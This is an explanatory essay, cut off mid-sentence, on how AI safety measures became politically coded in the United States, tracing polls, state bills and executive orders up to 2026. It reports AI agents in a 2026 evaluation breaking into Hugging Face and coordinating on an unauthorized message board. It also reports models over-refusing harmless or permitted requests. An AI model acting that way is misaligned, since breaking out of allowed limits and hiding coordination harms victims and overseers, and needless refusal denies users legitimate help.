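# How AI safety became politically coded, and what that does to its adoption

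## What does it mean for a safety measure to be politically coded?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, whether the developer chooses it or the law requires it. In the United States, some safeguards have also taken on a political meaning. People treat a proposal to test a model, or a chatbot's refusal to help, as a sign of which political side someone is on.

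A safety measure is politically coded when the public or officials see it as belonging to one party or ideology, regardless of what it does. A rule requiring developers to check whether their models can help someone make nerve agents isn't obviously partisan, but people could start to see it as partisan overnight if a president attacked it, even if its text stayed the same.

### The safeguards in dispute

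Developers train models to refuse, or decline to answer, harmful requests, and some add a separate filter that blocks requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested 16 recent models with 200 harmful prompts each. The models complied wholly or partly in 21% of cases, and in 2% an error message showed that a filter had blocked the request.

Export rules limit foreign sales of advanced AI chips and related technology. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that the rules stem from concern about what malicious actors and rival militaries could do with such chips. *Beyond Chips*, from the think tank American Action Forum, traces how the rules spread from hardware to rented cloud computing and, in 2026, to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

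Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain models. (An export licence, by contrast, covers only a sale.) Opponents of licensing often warn of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out rivals.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protections, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Eight name conditions under which they would halt development.

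Companies create some safety measures, such as refusals and frameworks, and governments create others, such as export rules and licensing schemes. This division is becoming less clear, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow the kind of framework that companies first adopted voluntarily in 2023.

### Disagreement, party gaps, party cues and distrust

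Americans can be split over AI rules in several different ways. One is simple disagreement. Some people oppose a testing rule because they think it costs too much, others because they think the danger is imaginary, and such people may be equally common in both parties.

A party gap is the percentage-point difference between Democrats' and Republicans' support for the same thing. It does not identify the cause, which may be what leaders have said recently or much older differences over how much government should do. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders favour or oppose something, and supporters may follow it.

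People may also distrust whoever would enforce a measure, which pollsters can easily mistake for opposition to the measure itself. A voter may want outside testing of powerful models but reject it if the other party's president appointed the head of the agency doing the testing. Which party is more distrustful can change when the presidency passes to the other party. Pew Research Center reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This does not show that Democrats had turned against regulation.

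A hypothetical poll shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a pollster asks about a rule requiring outside tests of the most powerful models, and randomly assigns people to two versions of the question. Some people read only a description of the rule, while others also read that Democratic leaders back it and Republican leaders oppose it.

| Support for the rule (invented numbers) | Without cue | With cue | Effect of the cue |
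|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Republicans | 68% | 52% | −16 points |
| Party gap | 2 points | 24 points | +22 points |

The party gap is the difference between Democrats and Republicans under the same wording. It is 2 points without the cue (70 − 68) and 24 points with it (76 − 52). The cue's effect is the difference between the two wordings within one party. It is +6 points for Democrats (76 − 70) and −16 points for Republicans (52 − 68). The gap therefore widens by 6 − (−16) = 22 points, and Republicans account for 16 of those.

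Without the cue, about three in ten people in each party decline to support the rule, so people disagree about it, but there is almost no gap between the parties. With the cue, the gap is 24 points, but a majority of Republicans still support the rule, so it would be wrong to report that "Republicans reject AI testing." Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the cue must have caused the difference in results, apart from sampling error. A pollster who asked only the version with the cue would have found the same 24-point gap but couldn't have told how much of it the cue produced. Ordinary polls have this problem whenever most respondents have already heard where the parties stand.

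*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested how far people follow partisan cues by giving respondents real examples of liberal and conservative positions that Donald Trump had taken. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people with little political knowledge were the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that respondents were less willing to follow Trump in the ideologically "wrong" direction on issues they personally cared about. When his position matched the traditional party line, caring about the issue made the cue stronger.

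Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that people tend to follow their party on policies they can't easily place as liberal or conservative, such as the balance between sales and income taxes, and need less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about the policy weakened the effect of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not.

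This evidence suggests that political cues are likely to influence opinion on AI safeguards, since few voters have any reason to know what a capability threshold is. But the evidence comes from other issues, and the pattern might not hold if people come to care a great deal about AI or learn more about the particular measures.

On a new issue, the parties must take sides before they can give cues. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied AI policymaking in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and identified four possible triggers of polarization: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the bill falls under. A bill about faulty software, with a professor as its chief witness, may pass quietly. But if a bill ties a similar worry to policing and race, and a civil rights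 group champions it, legislators already know which side they are expected to take. Some policy tools, such as licensing, immediately raise the question of who makes and oversees the rules, which can reopen old disputes over the size of government and regulatory capture.

### Partisan coding and liberty coding

Partisan coding divides Democrats from Republicans, while liberty coding means people see a safeguard as the state or a company interfering with a person who ought to be left alone. People of any party or none can object to licensing as government control over who may build software, or to refusals as corporate control over what people may ask.

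Refusals are easy to see as a liberty issue, partly because of how models word them. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given: no reason, inability, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied on the last reason, which blames the user for asking instead of attributing the refusal to the product's limits.

Whether a refusal should be called censorship depends on what prompted it. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) treat censorship as a subset of refusals, the ones caused by the political sensitivity of the request. To detect it, they reduce a prompt to its topics and ask the model whether it can answer questions about them. If the model refuses even that, they count the refusal as censorship. Users don't have this test, and to them a refusal to explain a poison can look the same as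 a refusal to discuss a protest.

Liberty coding can cut across party lines. Axios reported in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that in August 2026 Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was seeking common ground on surveillance with libertarian lawmakers on the right. Appeals to liberty can also support safeguards. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, includes the argument that chatbots which persuade and manipulate "assault our liberty", which would be a reason to restrain them. The post grants that such arguments seem to have had little political influence.

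The two kinds of coding can also merge, when one party takes up a liberty complaint as its own. This is roughly what happened with social media. Leicht observes in *AI & Jobs* that few on the right have forgotten years of perceived "woke" rule over platforms. Anyone could complain about companies controlling speech, but in American politics the complaint has a recognisably Republican history. Developers use the language of liberty too. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about a February 2025 revision of its written rules for model behaviour, OpenAI explicitly embraced "intellectual freedom" while also setting out the reasons its models should refuse requests.

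### What "safety" already meant

Long before chatbots became popular, social media companies had "trust and safety" departments that wrote and enforced the rules on what users could post. "Safety" there meant content moderation, such as removing posts, suspending accounts, and handling harassment. Someone who resented those decisions could reasonably hear "AI safety" as more of the same. Yadav and colleagues make the same connection in their research, describing model refusals as a newer and subtler form of censorship that follows on from platform moderation. They built half of their test prompts from tweets that Twitter had removed, either for breaking its own rules or at a government's request.

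Researchers used at least two further meanings. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe AI safety as growing out of philosophical work on existential risk and becoming a technical field concerned with keeping powerful systems under control. In their account, AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and concerns harms that systems already cause, such as bias in hiring or policing. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to ask what objective it was given, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests that objective served.

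These communities were separate before the public paid much attention to either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but a group of researchers who also worked on AI's harms attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that the tension was already several years old. It reports that some critics had dismissed the ethics researchers' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", so a form of political coding existed within the field too.

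Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified each by its vocabulary, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two sides. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the divide is less clean than it looks from those figures. Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals. They also argue that reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

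A politician who attacks "AI safety" may mean content moderation or corrections for racial bias, but a listener may apply the attack to tests for bioweapons risk. Listeners can also extend approval of one measure to another.

### The main groups

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a field guide that also follows the groups' spending in the 2026 midterms, sorts the people who shape American AI politics into six factions. Five of them matter most for the coding of safeguards:

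- The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who want fast AI development and few rules.
- MAGA populists are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and want AI restrained for the sake of workers, families and local communities.
- AI safety advocates think that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading developers, with support from both parties.
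- AI ethics advocates want fairness, accountability and transparency in the systems that companies and governments already use.
- Left-wing AI populists care most about who controls AI, and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

The tech right and the MAGA populists belong to the same party but want opposite things, so a Republican voter looking for the party's position on a safeguard may find two. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among the prominent conservatives who have voiced the populists' fears. Alliances can also cross party lines. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of one AI bill.

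### How coding could change what developers do

Political coding matters for safety only if it changes which safeguards exist or how well they work. The usual account has four stages. First, leaders signal that a safeguard belongs to one side. Their supporters then adjust their opinions. Next, legislators and agencies write these partisan positions into law and into procurement, meaning what AI the government buys and on what conditions. Finally, developers drop, keep or strengthen safeguards in response.

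Any of these steps can fail to happen. Voters may ignore the signal, or their support may fall a good deal without turning into opposition, as it did among Republicans in the invented poll. Congress may pass nothing even if opinion shifts. Some steps can also be skipped. A president can change an export rule or a purchasing condition without persuading any voters, and a company that wants government contracts may act on a speech before any rule exists. Voters and developers also influence politicians, through polls and lobbying.

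The last stage is the hardest to establish. Developers also alter safeguards for ordinary reasons, such as customer complaints about needless refusals, a competitor's faster release, or a better technique. If a company loosens its refusals a month after an election, the timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with a new model that is better at distinguishing a novelist's question about poison from a poisoner's. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence such as internal documents, contract terms, or the behaviour of similar companies that faced less pressure.

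## How did AI policy go from bipartisan to contested?

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law regulating the algorithms that courts use to judge whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Republicans dominated the legislature and the bill took away companies' trade-secret protection, yet it passed unanimously. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and some won broad support in Republican, Democratic and closely divided states. Jacobson and colleagues list thirteen AI bills in Congress that had backing from both parties. By September 2026 a Republican president was blaming "negative forces" for warnings about AI, while Democratic leaders were calling for urgent action.

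### What state legislators thought before the parties took sides

Jacobson and colleagues studied the early period in two ways. In December 2021 they emailed a short survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. They also read or watched the hearings, debates and votes behind four cases of AI regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They left out laws that only set up a task force, because the parties rarely fight over those.

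| Legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| they would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
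| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 points |

Legislators in both parties thought AI was risky, and 65% of the sample wanted to start regulating it right away, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about how to regulate it. Most Republicans preferred that government monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

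Forty-five percent of legislators said they would support requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, a proposal directly relevant to the later fights over testing. Support again did not differ significantly between the parties.

The researchers also looked for the main lines of disagreement among the 91 legislators who answered all twelve of the survey's central questions. The largest, which accounted for 54% of the variation in answers, was between enthusiasm for innovation and concern for ethics and careful management. Party had little to do with legislators' positions on it, but mattered more on a second line of disagreement, which accounted for 21%.

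### The four triggers at work

The Idaho bill nearly failed because of how its supporters defined the problem, which is the first of four triggers of polarization that Jacobson and colleagues identify. Supporters began by warning that the algorithms could carry racial bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the known unfairness of cash bail. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that, whatever one thought about bias, nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. He dropped the requirement that developers show their tools to be free of bias but kept the requirement to open them to inspection, and the bill won every vote.

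Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool can affect bipartisan support. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI will review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later legislators took up an amendment that would have required companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment carried no penalties, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

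In Colorado, witnesses seem to have affected Republican support for two AI bills. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. It was stricter, but more Republicans voted for it. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology.

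The last trigger is the established policy area that a proposal falls under, as the same facial recognition bill illustrates. A bill about police alone would have reopened an old argument about policing, and adding schools made it harder to see the bill as part of that argument. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", when a bill's supporters look for the policy area where it has the best chance. Something similar happened in Idaho, where legislators who had objected to a bill about criminal justice became interested in one about the government's use of software after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that had decided people's Medicaid benefits.

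Commercial interest also played a part. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, took a central part in drafting the Idaho bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a reason to want the software restricted.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement between the two parties was "pseudo-consensus". A Republican could accept a notice requirement because it cost little and implied that using AI in hiring was fine, while a Democrat could accept it as a first step towards tougher rules. They would vote the same way on the first bill and disagree on the second, which is roughly what happened in Illinois.

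The study is small. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so each of them moves the Democratic figures by more than two points. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. People who answer an email about AI policy may also care about it more than their colleagues do. The case studies cover only enacted laws, so they exclude any bill that died in a party fight, which probably makes the period look less partisan than it was. The cases also differ in several ways at once. Colorado's two bills had different witnesses, but they also dealt with different industries and harms, so comparing them can't show which difference won the Republican votes.

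### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

The case studies end in 2022, but the four triggers help make sense of what happened next in Washington. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which would require standardized evaluations. Developers had to send the government the results of their own safety tests before releasing new models, as Axios explained in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), but they did not need permission to release them.

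This was a fairly mild policy tool, similar to the risk assessments that state legislators of both parties had supported at similar rates. But the reporting was compulsory, and Biden's order put testing for dangerous capabilities in the same document as a principle on equity and civil rights. Defining the problem in those terms had divided legislators in Illinois and Colorado.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The first complaint is an objection to the order as a policy tool, while the second changes the problem from dangerous models to politically slanted ones and moves AI into the existing fight over speech and culture. The platform also gave Republican officials a party position to follow, which they had lacked when Idaho voted.

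Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made both complaints from the platform government policy. In the text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, he described certain earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and asked for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that Axios recalled in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). His speech redefined the problem. It neither responded to a particular rule nor changed one, but it made "safety" a word that a loyal Republican official might hesitate to use.

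The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, on the same day as an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed the plan's introduction and cited both the January order and the Paris speech. They presented AI as a race that America had to win through faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership abroad. This treated AI as a matter of industrial policy and competition with China, which made it easy to describe safeguards as a handicap.

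Yet the plan kept much of what safety researchers had asked for, including government evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks and research on making models easier to understand and control. But officials were to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. Trump's advisers made their deepest cuts to work that sounded Democratic. The government body that tested models under Biden kept testing them under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so Axios's later claim that Trump spent his first year dismantling every meaningful Biden-era safety effort seems too strong.

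### Testing returns after Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use on safety grounds. Mythos could find software security flaws extraordinarily quickly, and OpenAI soon had a model that matched it. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, but by the start of May White House officials were looking for ways to let agencies use its new models and discussing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting models before release. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios described this as a sharp change of approach in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

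Officials now described the problem as cyberattacks, and most Republicans already see defending the country's networks as the government's job. This moved the disagreement inside the administration, where economic and technology advisers worried about delays to new products and national security officials worried about a major attack.

The White House had a draft executive order on AI ready in late May and had invited technology executives to the signing. It cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

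He signed a very similar order on 2 June. Under it, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling, and their developers may give the government early access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. CAISI got no role. It had been told to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements while the White House worked out the order, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

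Trump now had his own testing programme. Yet in the purpose section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had imposed. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would stay voluntary and warned that officials could use such orders to gain control over content.

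Democrats were divided too. In early June Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft federal framework that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A panel of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues refused to support it the same day, as did the country's largest union federation and a leading AI safety group. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) quotes Lieu promising a Democratic framework by the end of the year. Obernolte also lacked firm Republican backing, since Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to a committee chairman for AI legislation instead.

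### The break-ins and the call to slow down

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents.

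Before these incidents, a politician could call loss of control over AI speculative, much as the witness in Idaho had called biased algorithms theoretical. A named victim made that harder to say than a research paper on the same danger would have. The federal response was the voluntary framework from the June order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had completed it by the order's August deadline after showing a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it to the public as concern about the threats grew.

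In September the heads of the leading laboratories began to ask for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must "pace the frontier", and Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reported similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces", whom he did not name, for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added that "whoever wins AI wins".

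His allies had a more developed reply, which reflected a suspicion that the biggest companies were raising the alarm in the hope of regulatory capture. Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to slow their competitors. The reply has some force as a test of sincerity, but it doesn't address the competitive problem. The usual argument for a rule that binds everyone is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, and the danger from the others remains.

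House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium, but he was less dismissive than Trump. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and he wanted the president, congressional leaders and the lab heads to meet as soon as possible to work out a common approach to safety.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but on little else. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting of his members to discuss what to do, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee that could subpoena witnesses. Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI submit its models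 to federal safety reviews.

Republicans weren't united behind Trump either. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrow bill that would make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

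A deal briefly looked possible. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By 29 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, were unsure whether the senators could introduce one before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation, and Basu noted that any serious bill would have to survive his veto. That gave senators in both parties little reason to settle their differences over the details.

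### From an accord to an auditor deadline

On the day the stalled talks made the news, the White House announced an accord with the industry and an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

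The task force soon went beyond friendly cooperation. In mid-October it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). By early December it had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

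That deadline appears in *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), which also describes three bills before Congress on 4 December. Democrats had won the midterms and were due to take over Congress in January. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. It has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.
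- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is a revised version of the Trahan and Obernolte draft, and the least prescriptive of the three. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Democrats had moved from expressing urgency to writing legislation, though they still had several plans rather than one. Hashim and colleagues write that the approval requirement in Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

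### Did leaders divide the parties, or did binding rules?

The argument that leaders made AI safety partisan rests mainly on timing. In the winter of 2021–22, state legislators in both parties gave similar support to risk assessments. Biden then ordered something comparable, and within nine months the Republican platform had condemned the order as left-wing. Trump scrapped it, but by the end of 2026 his officials wanted incident reports, outside auditors and early access to models. If Republican leaders had judged safeguards by their content, their position should not have moved so far in under two years.

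An innocent explanation for part of that movement is that the models changed. Someone could reasonably have thought that the systems of 2023 did not justify compulsory reporting and that Mythos did. But this doesn't explain why Trump still attacked his predecessor in his order on testing, or why he left out the agency with the most testing experience.

The other account is that the parties were certain to divide once proposals included binding rules. Evidence from before Biden's order supports this. The 29-point gap over formal regulation and the party-line vote on insurance in Colorado both came when there was no national fight over AI safety to imitate. Much of what followed also fits. Trump's June order rules out licensing, Vance preferred an accord to a law, and only one Republican has put her name to any of the three bills that would let the government block a model. On this view, the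 parties agreed in 2019 only because proposals did not yet require much.

Still, binding rules don't always divide the parties. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was binding and won Republican votes. Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating over mandatory testing in September 2026. And Vance made an issue of safety in Paris even though no rule was under discussion.

Old differences over government power probably explain why agreement gets harder as a bill gets tougher, and leaders' choices explain why even mild measures and the word "safety" became partisan. Leaders could have chosen otherwise, as Chaney did in Idaho when he gave up an argument about race to keep a rule about secrecy. It is harder to say how much each cause matters, because after 2023 the proposals became stricter while the rhetoric became more partisan. A binding safeguard with Trump's open support would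 help separate the two causes. The auditor deadline comes closest, but it came from the White House, so Republicans in Congress have not had to vote on it.

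## Why did model refusals come to be called censorship?

Anyone who uses a chatbot can run into a refusal, while few voters will ever read an auditing rule. Many complaints about refusals concern race, gender and other contested social issues, but some critics apply them to AI safety as a whole. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, likens the word "safety" to "misinformation" during the pandemic and calls it "a smokescreen for political censorship". The way developers train models to refuse partly explains why people extend these complaints to the whole field.

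### How a model learns to refuse

A newly trained language model has not yet learned to refuse requests, or even to answer them. It has learned to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, so if someone types "What is the capital of France?" it may well continue with another question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the two further stages that turn it into an assistant. First, developers train it on requests paired with good responses. Then they have it write several answers to each prompt and ask people to rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. Some developers now use another AI model to do part of the ranking.

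Most refusals come from these rankings. If raters rank "I can't help with that" above a recipe for nerve gas, the assistant learns to decline requests that look similar. It generalizes from the prompts it was trained on (about 33,000 for the reward model of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT) rather than following a complete list of forbidden topics. Its developers therefore can't be sure beforehand which requests it will refuse.

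The raters apply written rules and their own judgment. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Developers can add further controls after training, such as standing instructions about political questions, a classifier that blocks a request before it reaches the model, or a filter that changes the answer before the user sees it. Developers disclose only some of these rules and controls, so outsiders usually can't tell which step caused a refusal.

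### Why political questions get similar treatment

Developers use the same process to shape answers about nerve gas and abortion, but their reasons for caution differ. Refusing to explain a weapon protects its possible victims, while caution about abortion, in Timoneda's account, largely protects the developer. Users can quote a direct answer as the company's opinion, and a model that tells each user what they want to hear looks manipulative once people compare answers. Declining to take a position avoids both problems but makes the model less helpful.

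The resulting refusals can sound much the same. In one example from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Llama 2 refused to draft a tweet supporting legal abortion because it could not write something that "promotes or glorifies abortion", wording better suited to refusing a request for terrorist propaganda. In another, Claude 3 Haiku declined to write an email encouraging atheism, partly because the email might count as propaganda. Both models are old. Neither refusal fits the theory that developers silence only conservatives.

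Hedging is a milder form of the same caution. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal whenever the system declines to give its own view, even if it sets out both sides at length. By this standard, Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times it was asked about abortion. It withheld a verdict, which is different from withholding information, but a user who has pressed it twice for a direct answer may see the two as the same.

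Someone who has seen a model refuse to take sides on abortion, and then learns that the company also blocks certain questions about viruses, may suspect the same motive in both cases. The suspicion is reasonable, because the user can't see the rulebook or the filter. But the refusal on abortion is not evidence that the weapons filter is political.

### From content moderation to "woke AI"

After years of fighting over social media moderation, conservatives already used the word "censorship" when a technology company decided what people could say. ChatGPT reached more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022, and Brookings' *The politics of AI* listed political bias among the main problems with such chatbots. A 2023 study placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left. That same year, Elon Musk's company xAI offered its own chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to assistants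 it considered too "woke". An early audit found that Grok also leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral.

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures received Vikings, popes and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. Google explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become far too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people while it looked for a fix. Critics no longer needed a questionnaire to make their point, since anyone could see what was wrong with the pictures. The episode also linked refusals to efforts to correct for racial bias, because the mistaken refusals and the inaccurate pictures had appeared in the same product at the same time.

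Congress took up the complaint the following year. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reported that the requests went back five years and concerned efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

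Despite that headline, these were letters, not subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's list of Jordan's requests shows that in the two weeks before the letters, he had sent subpoenas about censorship to X, TikTok, Rumble, Microsoft and Alphabet, among others. He was extending an investigation of online platforms to AI, and he now treated work against algorithmic discrimination as possible evidence of censorship.

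Four months later President Trump turned the complaint into purchasing policy. He signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order opens with three examples. One is the altered historical pictures, though it doesn't name Gemini. Another is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The last is a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

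### What the order and its guidance require

The order applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. It leaves the private market alone, and even states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work there. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

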